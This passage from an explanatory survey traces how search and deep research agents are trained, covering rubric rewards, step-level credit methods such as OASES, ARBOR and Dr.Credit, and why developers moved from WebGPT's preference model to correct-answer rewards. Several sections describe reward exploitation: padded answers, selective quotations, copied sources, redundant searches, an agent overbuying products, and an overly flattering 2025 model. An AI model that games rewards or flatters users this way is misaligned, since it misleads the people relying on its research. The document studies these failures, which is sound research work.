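About 58% of the criteria check a fact against specific documents, and the others check reasoning or synthesis. The documents come from Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. The agent also searches these local collections during training, which avoids the cost and delays of live search. It uses the live web only in testing.

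The developers tested the rubrics by taking 750 reports and replacing three to five facts in each, such as names or dates, with plausible errors. The evidence-tree rubrics gave the original report the higher score in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for rubrics written from the question and search results. In training runs that used the same questions, models trained with evidence-tree rubrics averaged 67.1 on three tests, compared with 64.8 for rubrics written from the question alone and 63.3 for those written with search results. Search results had helped in Shao and colleagues' experiment, so their value seems to depend on how the rubric writer uses them.

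The developers' main claim is that their agent takes less computing to train. The 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.3 on ScholarQA, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench after 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 68.2 for an earlier version of DR Tulu after about 9,700. The DR Tulu figures in the table above come from a run of 27,000 GPU-hours and average 69.8 on the same tests. The new agent is 1.5 points behind that version at about a thirty-sixth of the GPU-hours, although the two teams used different processors. Doubling the number of training questions raised the new agent's average to 69.4.

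### Rubrics and WebGPT's reward model

These training signals all reward an agent based on a judgment of its whole answer. They differ in who sets the standard and in how an agent might raise its score without doing better research.

| Signal | Who sets the standard | What receives a score | Possible way to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT's reward model | Contractors who compare pairs of answers | The answer and its quotations, as one number | Longer answers, or quotations that convince without being representative |
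| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1, from search results and the agent's reports | The report, one criterion at a time | Copying sources to make citations look precise |
| Lv and colleagues | Experts who compare pairs, through a rubric generator | The report, one criterion at a time | Features that go along with the experts' choices, possibly including length |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | A language model, from retrieved documents | The report, one criterion at a time | Stating the expected facts, including any that the documents have wrong |

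A rubric makes such exploitation easier to find. If a reward model gives a padded answer a high score, the score alone doesn't show why, and correcting the model requires new comparisons and retraining. With a rubric, a developer can see which criteria earned the answer its points and add one that penalizes the fault. DR Tulu adds such criteria automatically. But someone, or some model, must first notice the fault. All three rubric systems also use language models to apply the criteria, so wording that misleads those models could still earn a reward.

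Rubrics only partly restore human judgment. WebGPT's labelers could notice that an answer missed the point in a way nobody had anticipated, but a rubric judge scores only the criteria on its list. In Lv and colleagues' system, the experts' choices influence the agent only through criteria that the generator can put into words.

All four signals are also limited because they score only the finished answer. If a report covers Dutch competition well, the rubric does not show which of thirty searches found the evidence.

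### When the final score teaches nothing

Outcome rewards for short answers have the same problem, in two forms. First, a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, so the searches in those attempts are wasted. *ARBOR* measured how often this happened in training three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and found identical rewards within 40.7% to 48.0% of groups. For the 8-billion-parameter model, every attempt was right in 23.5% of groups, every attempt was wrong in 14.3%, and every attempt earned the same partial credit in 2.9%.

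Second, good searches lose credit when the final answer is wrong, as in trajectory C. This matters more as searches get longer, because one mistake at the end can count against dozens of useful steps.

### Rewarding each search for what it adds

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, reward each search by how much it improves the model's ability to answer the question. After every search, a program pauses the trajectory and asks the model to answer from what it has so far. It compares this trial answer with the reference answer, just as it will compare the final one. If $\gamma_t$ is the score after search $t$, and $\gamma_0$ is the score before any search, the reward for search $t$ is

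$$r_t = \alpha\,(\gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1})$$

with $\alpha$ normally 0.5. The final answer gets its usual reward as well. The trial answers do not enter the trajectory, so the agent continues as if nobody had asked.

The following table applies this to the *Blade Runner* question. Suppose the model cannot answer it at first or after learning that Dick wrote the novel, but answers "Chicago" once it has the page on his life. B searches only once, finds the wrong *Bladerunner*, and then guesses.

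| Trajectory | Trial scores | Search rewards | Final reward | Total | Total with outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

C's second search now earns a reward even though the final answer is wrong, and A scores higher than B. The correction is incomplete because later rewards also count towards earlier actions, so B's careless search still benefits from the lucky guess. A's first search made the second possible but earns nothing directly, so it gets credit only through later rewards. Zhang and colleagues train with PPO, whose critic can credit steps separately.

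The search rewards in a trajectory add up to $\alpha(\gamma_T - \gamma_0)$, where $T$ is the number of searches, because the intermediate scores cancel. An agent therefore cannot collect more reward just by making extra searches. A search that adds nothing earns 0, and if a search confuses the model, the agent loses as much reward as it regains when the model recovers.

A trial answer shows how useful a search was only if the model can use the evidence it has. Zhang and colleagues therefore also train the model on the trial answers, with $\gamma_t$ as their reward. They call this co-training because the same model learns to search and to judge how far its search has progressed. As a side effect, the model is rewarded for answering correctly before it has searched, which encourages it to answer from memory.

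They removed the parts of the method one at a time, with these F1 scores:

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search rewards, no co-training | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| Co-training only | 58.8 | 58.6 | 27.6 |
| Search rewards, trial answers from the untrained-for-this policy | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 |
| Search rewards, trial answers from GPT-4o | 57.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 |
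| Full method | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 |

The full method gained about 2 points over a plain outcome reward. Without co-training, search rewards lowered performance on two of the three sets, even when GPT-4o wrote the trial answers. A stronger evaluator did not help, perhaps because it can answer from evidence that the smaller model cannot yet use.

Across five question sets, the full method averaged an F1 of 50.0, compared with 45.9 for R1-Searcher and 42.1 for Search-R1. Only part of this lead comes from the search rewards. On HotpotQA, the full method beat R1-Searcher by 5.1 points, but the plain version in the first row beat it by 2.9. The paper gives two F1 scores for the full method on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 58.1 in its main results and 59.7 in this comparison. This 1.6-point difference is nearly as large as the method's gain on that dataset.

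### Shared criteria, hints and records of evidence

OASES compares trial answers with a reference answer, so it cannot distinguish between two searches when neither makes the question answerable. *ARBOR* handles such cases with rubrics about the search itself. A language model compares successful and failed attempts at the same question and writes criteria for good searching. A program keeps the criteria that separate the attempts and tend to favor those with better answers. The model then merges recurring criteria into general ones, such as naming the person and the fact sought in a query. These general criteria apply to any question, including one that every attempt got wrong.

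At each step, a judge compares pairs of attempts under two of these criteria, and the result adds a small amount to the reward. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 40.7% to 23.4%. Average accuracy on four sets of multi-step questions, as graded by a judge model, rose from 56.9% with plain GRPO to 61.1%, while exact match rose by only 2.0 points.

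Fewer groups were uniform, so the judge did find differences between attempts, but those differences may not matter. When every attempt has failed, GRPO can give a small difference full weight, as it can with a format reward, so a judge's mistake could count as much as a wrong answer does elsewhere. The accuracy gains suggest that the judge was right often enough. Criteria written separately for each question did worse, and they lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 4.1 points compared with plain GRPO.

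*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses hints to find the good steps in a failed attempt. A strong language model first collects about five short pieces of evidence for each training question. When an attempt fails, a copy of the agent is given this evidence and the wrong answer. The method then compares the probability of each step under this informed copy and under the agent. If a step is twice as probable under the informed copy, its penalty is halved. If it is less probable, its penalty grows, up to a limit. The final reward still determines whether training makes the attempt more or less likely.

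After 100 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 46.0 across BrowseComp, GAIA and FRAMES, compared with 43.6 for one trained with GRPO. FRAMES is another test of questions that need several sources. The agent also beat one trained with GRPO for 200 steps, and the extra computation added about 5% to each step. On BrowseComp, the score rose from 13.6% to 15.7%, still far below the best commercial agents.

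When Wu and colleagues weighted whole steps, the agent scored 14.5% on a subset of BrowseComp after 50 steps, compared with 12.8% for GRPO and 11.8% when they weighted each token separately. Training the agent to imitate the informed copy directly also gave 11.8%. The informed copy could see the evidence, so it needed only 3.5 turns on average instead of 17.7, and the agent learned from it to stop searching early. The method has no effect on a group in which every attempt gets the same reward, because the advantages are all zero and remain zero after weighting.

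For long reports, a step-level reward has to work without a reference answer. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the report's rubric to score the research as well as the report. For each criterion, a judge records the evidence the agent has found so far, and a page the agent opens earns credit only for what it adds to that record. In the Hanseatic example, the first page on Dutch competition would earn credit, a second page with the same facts would earn none, and a third with figures for Dutch shipping in the Baltic might earn some. A search earns credit for leading to useful pages, and a smaller amount for evidence in its result snippets. The program compares these credits across all the research steps for a question and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

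Zhu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-8B on questions from *DEEPRUBRIC* and compared them on four tests of long answers. Imitation alone gave an average score of 52.4, GRPO with rubric scores for the report gave 58.2, and adding credit for research steps gave 61.7. The step-level credit raised the score on every test, by 2.9 to 4.4 points. With the same two tools, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 63.0 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 60.2, although both may do better with more elaborate tools.

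Because the credit is for finding evidence, an agent could earn some by opening useful pages without using their contents in the report. The separate reward for the finished report should limit this.

### Outcome and step-level rewards under the same conditions

Each of these teams tested its own method with its own questions, search tools and settings. Zhao and colleagues retrained an outcome-only method and three older step-level methods under common conditions, with the same 9,000 questions, code and GRPO objective. The outcome-only method was Search-R1 with exact match. The others assign credit to steps in different ways:

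- **GiGPO** finds steps in different attempts that start from similar situations and compares how they turned out.
- **IGPO** rewards each search by how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
- **Tree-GRPO** splits an attempt into several branches partway through and compares the branches.

Zhao and colleagues first added the missing supporting documents to the search collection, the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training on the incomplete copy had lowered scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the typical difference between methods. It had also changed the methods' ranking, moving Search-R1 from first place to third.

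The table shows the average exact-match percentage on five question sets, with each row's best score in bold. Hermes is a tool-call format that the Qwen models had already learned, and the Search-R1 format uses the simple tags described earlier.

| Model and format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Hermes | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hermes | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
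| Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Search-R1 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, Search-R1 | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The outcome-only method was best in three of the five settings, including the one with the highest score overall. Step-level credit raised the scores of the two instruction-tuned models by up to 3.0 points in the less familiar Search-R1 format. But switching Qwen3-8B to the familiar format raised the outcome-only score by 7.1 points, more than any step-level method added.

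The worst failures came from IGPO, and the base model trained with it ended up searching exactly once per question. Zhao and colleagues attribute these failures to weak models, whose probability for the correct answer is a poor measure of what a search has added. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that search rewards can do harm when the evaluator does not suit the agent.

Step-level rewards also changed how the agents searched, and not always for the better. To measure this, Zhao and colleagues paused trained agents before each search, had the untrained model write the next query from the same history, and compared the documents that the two queries retrieved.

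GiGPO's agent found 49.6% of the supporting documents per search, compared with 40.0% for the untrained model, but it searched the least, probably because its rewards shrink with every additional step. IGPO's agent searched the most, about three times per question, and 40.2% of what it found repeated earlier results. Its reward for every gain in information apparently encouraged unnecessary searches. Only 4.2% of what the outcome-only agent found was repeated, but each of its queries found fewer supporting documents than the untrained model's, 37.2% compared with 41.7%. It did better by exploring in different directions, not by writing better queries.

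Credit for single steps should be most valuable in long searches, but Zhao and colleagues could not test this well because nearly all the questions need eight searches or fewer. Raising the limit from 4 searches to 32 in both training and testing lowered the scores of Search-R1, GiGPO and IGPO by about 5 points. The comparison also did not include OASES, ARBOR or the methods of Wu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues. The Wu and Zhu methods improved on GRPO in tests that call for longer research, but in each case the team that designed the method also trained the GRPO agent it was compared with.

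## Why the training signal changed

Every method in Zhao and colleagues' comparison treats a correct answer as the main thing to reward, whereas in 2021 WebGPT's reward came from what labelers preferred. Researchers and developers have given or implied six reasons for the change:

- the cost of human labels
- the exploitation of reward models
- starting models that no longer needed demonstrations
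- a better supply of checkable questions
- the example of reasoning models such as o1
- demand for research that takes many steps

If one of these set off the change, it should have appeared shortly before it. The table gives the dates.

| Condition | In place by |
|---|---|
| Large sets of questions with short answers | 2017 |
| Reinforcement learning with answer F1 as the reward | 2017 |
| Complaints about the cost of human judgment in training search agents | 2021 |
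| Measurements of how policies exploit reward models | 2022 |
| Models that can search after a few examples in a prompt | 2022 |
| A public reasoning model trained on correct answers (o1) | September 2024 |
| Large models trained to search with rewards for correct answers | February and March 2025 |

Most of these conditions had existed for more than two years when the training signal changed, so none of the older ones can by itself explain the timing.

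### Checkable questions were already plentiful

Buck and colleagues rewarded their agent with answer F1 in 2017, the year TriviaQA appeared. HotpotQA followed in 2018 and Natural Questions in 2019. Jin and colleagues trained their 2025 agent, Search-R1, on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, both of which predate WebGPT.

Nakano and colleagues drew 10% of the questions for WebGPT's reinforcement learning from TriviaQA and 90% from ELI5. A program could have checked the trivia answers, but the team scored every episode with the reward model. They had even trained a copy of GPT-3 to extract short answers from WebGPT's paragraphs, but used it only for testing.

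Nakano and colleagues asked people to compare answers because they wanted to improve paragraph-length answers. They cited earlier work which found that automatic scores such as ROUGE-L, which measures the words an answer shares in order with a reference text, are not meaningful for answers of this kind. This goal explains their choice better than any shortage of questions does.

Questions published by 2020 were hard enough to train a competitive agent, even with a reward from 2017. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the live web and changed one part of the method at a time. Their first version, trained on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with F1 as the reward, answered 61.4% of 1,176 test questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for Search-R1 and 56.6% for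 DeepResearcher. Part of this lead probably came from longer training, since the agent trained for 320 steps and DeepResearcher for 34.

Wan and colleagues later replaced half of the training data with much harder questions from a newer set, GenQAv4. The agent's responses grew from about 4,000 tokens to about 8,000, but it learned only slightly faster. Filtering both sets brought a further improvement. The team removed question-answer pairs that a language model flagged as faulty, which made up 62% of the older questions and 39% of the newer ones. They also had the starting model attempt each question 256 times, and kept newer questions that it answered correctly in 2.5% to 10% of attempts and older ones that it answered correctly in 2.5% to 50%. This removed most questions on which every attempt in a group would earn the same reward.

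Only 5,512 of 24,000 questions remained, and the agent trained on them scored higher than the one trained on the full mixture. This suggests that the supply of good questions affects how much an agent improves, not whether training on correct answers works at all. The finished agent answered only 6.2% of BrowseComp questions correctly, so better training questions may matter more for very hard searches. WebSailor, an agent of the same size trained on specially constructed questions, scored 5.6%.

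### The price of human judgment

Collecting WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons took roughly 5,150 hours of work, and Nakano and colleagues described human evaluation as noisy and expensive. In 2022, Menick and colleagues avoided demonstrations in GopherCite because they considered them expensive, but they still collected about 27,000 comparisons from human raters, more than WebGPT had used. The expense of human labels therefore helps explain why demonstrations declined, but not why training moved from preferences to correct answers three years later.

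Wan and colleagues call training with human feedback "extremely costly and inefficient", and give this as their reason for starting with F1. They did not measure this, but having people judge every attempt would be very slow. DeepResearcher made 4,096 attempts per training step. If people had compared those answers in pairs at WebGPT's pace of ten minutes per comparison, each step would have taken about 340 hours, and all 34 steps about 11,600.

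WebGPT avoided this expense by using its labelers' choices to train a reward model, which then scored as many answers as training needed. The remaining cost is keeping the reward model up to date as the policy's answers change. Menick and colleagues, for example, collected new ratings in each round of training. A reference answer does not need updating, because "Chicago" is equally correct whichever policy wrote it. Checkable questions therefore become cheaper per attempt as training runs grow longer, which made cost a stronger reason to use them in 2025 than in 2021.

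Human work remained part of the process. Josh Tobin, a leader of OpenAI's deep research product, called high-quality datasets one of the "hidden keys to success" in Sequoia Capital's February 2025 podcast interview *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Two months later, his colleague Isa Fulford discussed data creation on the podcast No Priors, in an episode whose program notes include a chapter called "Why human expert data matters".

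The summary of another interview, Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, calls building training environments "the new data labeling". The guests came from Prime Intellect, which hosts such environments and so has an interest in their importance. Still, the description fits what developers have disclosed: people who once compared finished answers now write tasks, reference answers and rubrics. OpenAI has not published how many hours its experts spent on this, so the size of any reduction in labor is unknown.

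### Reward models and their errors

The weakness of learned reward models was also known early. Nakano and colleagues reported in 2021 that WebGPT's reward model "can easily be overoptimized", especially by reinforcement learning, and their best system used it only to select answers. Two of WebGPT's lead researchers, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman, then worked with Gao on the 2022 experiments that measured the decline in true quality. Those experiments are the closest thing to a later assessment of WebGPT's training signal by people who built it, although they involved no browsing.

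In 2025, DeepSeek and Search-R1 both cited problems with learned reward models as a reason for avoiding them. This reason is plausible. A model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point, so exploitation of the reward model may have mattered more once developers wanted long training runs.

A direct test would be to train the same agent twice on the same questions, once for human preference and once for correct answers. Wen and colleagues came close to this, but their models did not search the web. Their results favored training for correctness.

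Search agents are a partial exception to the move away from learned judges. Wan and colleagues replaced the F1 reward with the verdict of a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each answer with the reference. Their agent scored well above the version trained with F1. A language-model judge can avoid an obvious weakness of F1. If the reference is "Chicago", F1 gives 2/3 to both the correct answer "Chicago, Illinois" and the wrong answer "not Chicago".

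The stronger Gemini model that graded the test agreed with the training judge 97.62% of the time. Training with rewards from GPT-5 Nano, an even cheaper judge from OpenAI, gave similar results. A test judge from the same family as the training judge may favor the agent, but the team checked 100 of the test judge's decisions by hand and found strong agreement.

Wan and colleagues' results suggest that a learned judge is much safer when it has a reference answer to compare with, because the reference leaves less room for persuasion. However, they trained for at most 320 steps, and new weaknesses might appear in a longer run.

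### Models that could already use a search engine

A model can't learn from a reward for correct answers if it never earns that reward, so Buck and colleagues pretrained their question rewriter, and Nakano and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations.

Two people who worked on agents at OpenAI attribute the success of reinforcement learning to better starting models. One of them, Shunyu Yao, had earlier led the work on ReAct. His essay *The Second Half* describes OpenAI's attempts to turn the internet into a game-like environment for reinforcement learning, which never came close to solving web navigation. In Yao's account, these attempts lacked the general knowledge that a model gains from language pretraining, which later made WebGPT possible.

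Tobin gave a similar account in the Sequoia Capital interview. He cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of pretraining to a cake, supervised training to the frosting and reinforcement learning to the cherries on top. Tobin said researchers in 2015 and 2016 were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake. Once pretraining and supervised training worked well, developers could use reinforcement learning for any task with a reward function.

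Experiments on format rewards support part of this account. Jin and colleagues' format reward helped their smallest base model considerably, while Wan and colleagues found that such a reward had almost no effect on an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. The two projects differed in other ways too, but their results are consistent with the idea that the format reward mainly teaches a skill that instruction-tuned models already have.

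The timing fits less well. PaLM could already search when prompted in 2022, so Google could presumably have tried rewards for correct answers then. But prompting worked well only with the largest version. University researchers usually train models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they had to wait until models of that size could follow the instructions. In September 2024, about half a year before the first results, Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models that most of the open projects used. OpenAI introduced o1 the same month, so the dates don't show how much of the change came from better starting models and how much from o1's example.

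### The example of o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Fulford told Sequoia Capital that the deep research project began about a year before the interview, which puts the start in early 2024. OpenAI was then having internal success, mostly on math and science, with models trained to think before they answer, and she and her colleagues decided to apply the same methods to browsing. DeepSeek-R1 cannot have influenced this decision, because DeepSeek released it in January 2025, less than two weeks before OpenAI launched deep research.

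Fulford and Sun (2025) explained in *Deep Research in the OpenAI Forum* that training models on math, science and code might also make them better at everyday research, but the team did not want to rely on that. It wanted to train on tasks that users cared about.

One of their training questions asks for the title of a paper published at a language-processing conference between 2018 and 2023. The first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. An agent might have to collect several years of papers and look up where each author worked, but a grader only has to compare one title with the correct answer.

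The open projects followed DeepSeek's example more directly. Jin and colleagues described Search-R1 as an extension of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch all appeared in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published its method. No other proposed cause came as close in time to the change.

It is harder to say what the example provided, because the mathematics was not new. Wan and colleagues compared GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's result, with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an algorithm from 2019 that adapts the much older REINFORCE. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same question:

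$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts. In the earlier group of four, A and B were right and scored 1, while C and D scored 0. The average reward of the other three attempts is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for C, so A gets a weight of 1 − 1/3 = +2/3 and C gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, and it learns only from attempts by the current version of the policy.

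RLOO scored higher than GRPO with the same amount of training. Wan and colleagues attribute this to RLOO's use of fresh attempts, since removing GRPO's other adjustments had no clear effect. If this result holds for larger models, DeepSeek's choice of algorithm was not essential, and by 2019 researchers had most of what they needed except a capable starting model.

DeepSeek and OpenAI showed that a simple reward could produce complex behavior in a pretrained model. Fulford and Sun list correcting errors, trying several strategies and breaking a problem into parts among the behaviors their models learned without instruction. A search agent needs the same behaviors when its first query leads to the wrong page. Before 2024, researchers had reason to expect that rewarding only correct answers would fail on long tasks, as reinforcement learning often had in earlier work on search. The DeepSeek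 and OpenAI results probably changed what people thought was worth trying.

Jin and colleagues found in their follow-up study that the reasoning models were not necessarily the best starting point. Not every team adopted reinforcement learning, either. *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes an agent that learned to scroll, click and type on real web pages through supervised training followed by rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own successful attempts. Its developers say they used far less training data than Search-R1 did.

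### What "end to end" meant

Fulford and Tobin argue for training deep research end to end mainly by comparing it with agents built as graphs of operations, in which a person decides the order of the steps and a language model makes the choices at some of them. Before he rejoined OpenAI, Tobin worked at a startup that built such agents. He found them useful for prototypes, but they soon failed in practice because nobody could foresee every situation. The models also made poor choices at some steps because their developers had not trained them for those decisions.

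Tobin summarized his view as "you get what you optimize for," meaning that developers should train directly for the outcome they want instead of combining models trained for other purposes. Fulford agreed that a fixed workflow still makes sense for a predictable task. Tobin gave similar reasons in TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025), which emphasizes that models trained on multi-step tasks recover more easily from failures.

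These statements explain why OpenAI preferred training to prompting and hand-written rules, but not why it replaced preferences with correct answers and rubrics. Nakano and colleagues had already described WebGPT as a way to improve retrieval and writing "in an end-to-end fashion". OpenAI trained the whole process in both systems on a judgment of its result, but the systems differed in who or what made that judgment.

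Tobin's maxim suggests a reason for the difference, although he did not apply it this way. A model trained on labelers' choices learns to write answers that labelers choose, which may be padded or quote sources selectively, while one trained on correct answers learns to get answers right, including by guessing.

### Longer tasks for users

WebGPT answered with a few paragraphs, while deep research could spend up to half an hour on a report. Fulford and Sun said that OpenAI chose not to limit the agent's time and aimed at tasks with economic value to users. Demand for this kind of work may have encouraged developers to train agents that search for longer.

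The length of searches does not explain the move away from human preferences. WebGPT could take up to 100 actions, and during reinforcement learning Nakano and colleagues varied the limit at random between 20 and 100. Its reward model, trained on human preferences, gave one score at the end, just as a correctness check does.

Demand for reports should have made checkable answers less attractive as a training signal, since a report has no reference answer. Wan and colleagues admit that their training questions are more concrete than users' questions, and that it is not feasible to list every valid answer to an abstract question. In a talk on the problem, Will Brown of Prime Intellect explains why real-world agent tasks lack verifiable rewards, then discusses alternatives such as judge models and rubrics.

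Demand most plausibly influenced the training signal indirectly. Users wanted long reports, which require an agent that can find information over many steps. Short-answer questions were an easy way to train that skill, and rubrics were then used to train the writing. OpenAI, however, trained deep research on both short-answer and rubric-graded tasks from the beginning.

### Whether human preference ever left

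Commercial developers may instead have kept using human preferences throughout and added new rewards to them. OpenAI's documents are consistent with this but do not confirm it.

In the deep research system card, OpenAI's description of the training mentions reference answers and rubrics but no preference model. But elsewhere OpenAI writes that "as with other models, post-training procedures may also reward factuality" and refusals that reduce bias. OpenAI does not say in the card whether these rewards came from people, a model or a fixed rule. It also reused safety data from o1's training.

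Deep research was also a specialized version of o3, which had its own training history. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which rates the company on what it discloses, gave OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquires data. It quotes OpenAI's statement that the data for o3 and o4-mini include information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The statement shows that people contributed to the training, but not how. They could have compared answers, or provided demonstrations, corrections or reference answers.

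In Sequoia Capital's July 2025 interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Edward Sun said that OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent with the same technique as o1 and rewarded it for completing tasks "efficiently and correctly". The agent combined deep research with a system that operates websites, and its training tasks included making slide decks and spreadsheets. A slide deck has no single correct version, so a person, a rubric or a judge model had to define success. Fulford expected the same methods to go much further but added that "we probably need other things too".

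She also pointed out that an agent can do harm while completing a task, for example by buying a hundred versions of a product to make sure the user likes one. Rewarding only the outcome would not discourage this, so developers have a reason to keep other training signals as well.

Human judgments also influenced the choice of model outside the reward. In an internal test of deep research, Fulford and Sun had experts judge whether the agent's answers were satisfactory. The pass rate was more closely related to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours an expert would need. If developers use such ratings to choose between model versions, human preferences shape the product even when they are not part of the training objective. Nakano and colleagues used human ratings in a similar way to tune WebGPT's behavior cloning.

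Preference training continued in general assistants, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's overly flattering 2025 model. A research agent that shares a base model or chat interface with such an assistant may inherit some of this training.

The open research agents provide better evidence because their developers published the whole process. Search-R1's best models had only been pretrained before Jin and colleagues began rewarding them for correct answers. Learning to find short answers therefore did not require human demonstrations or preference comparisons. However, short-answer tests do not measure tone, the choice of sources or the usefulness of a long report, and commercial developers would be most likely to keep relying on human judgments for these qualities.
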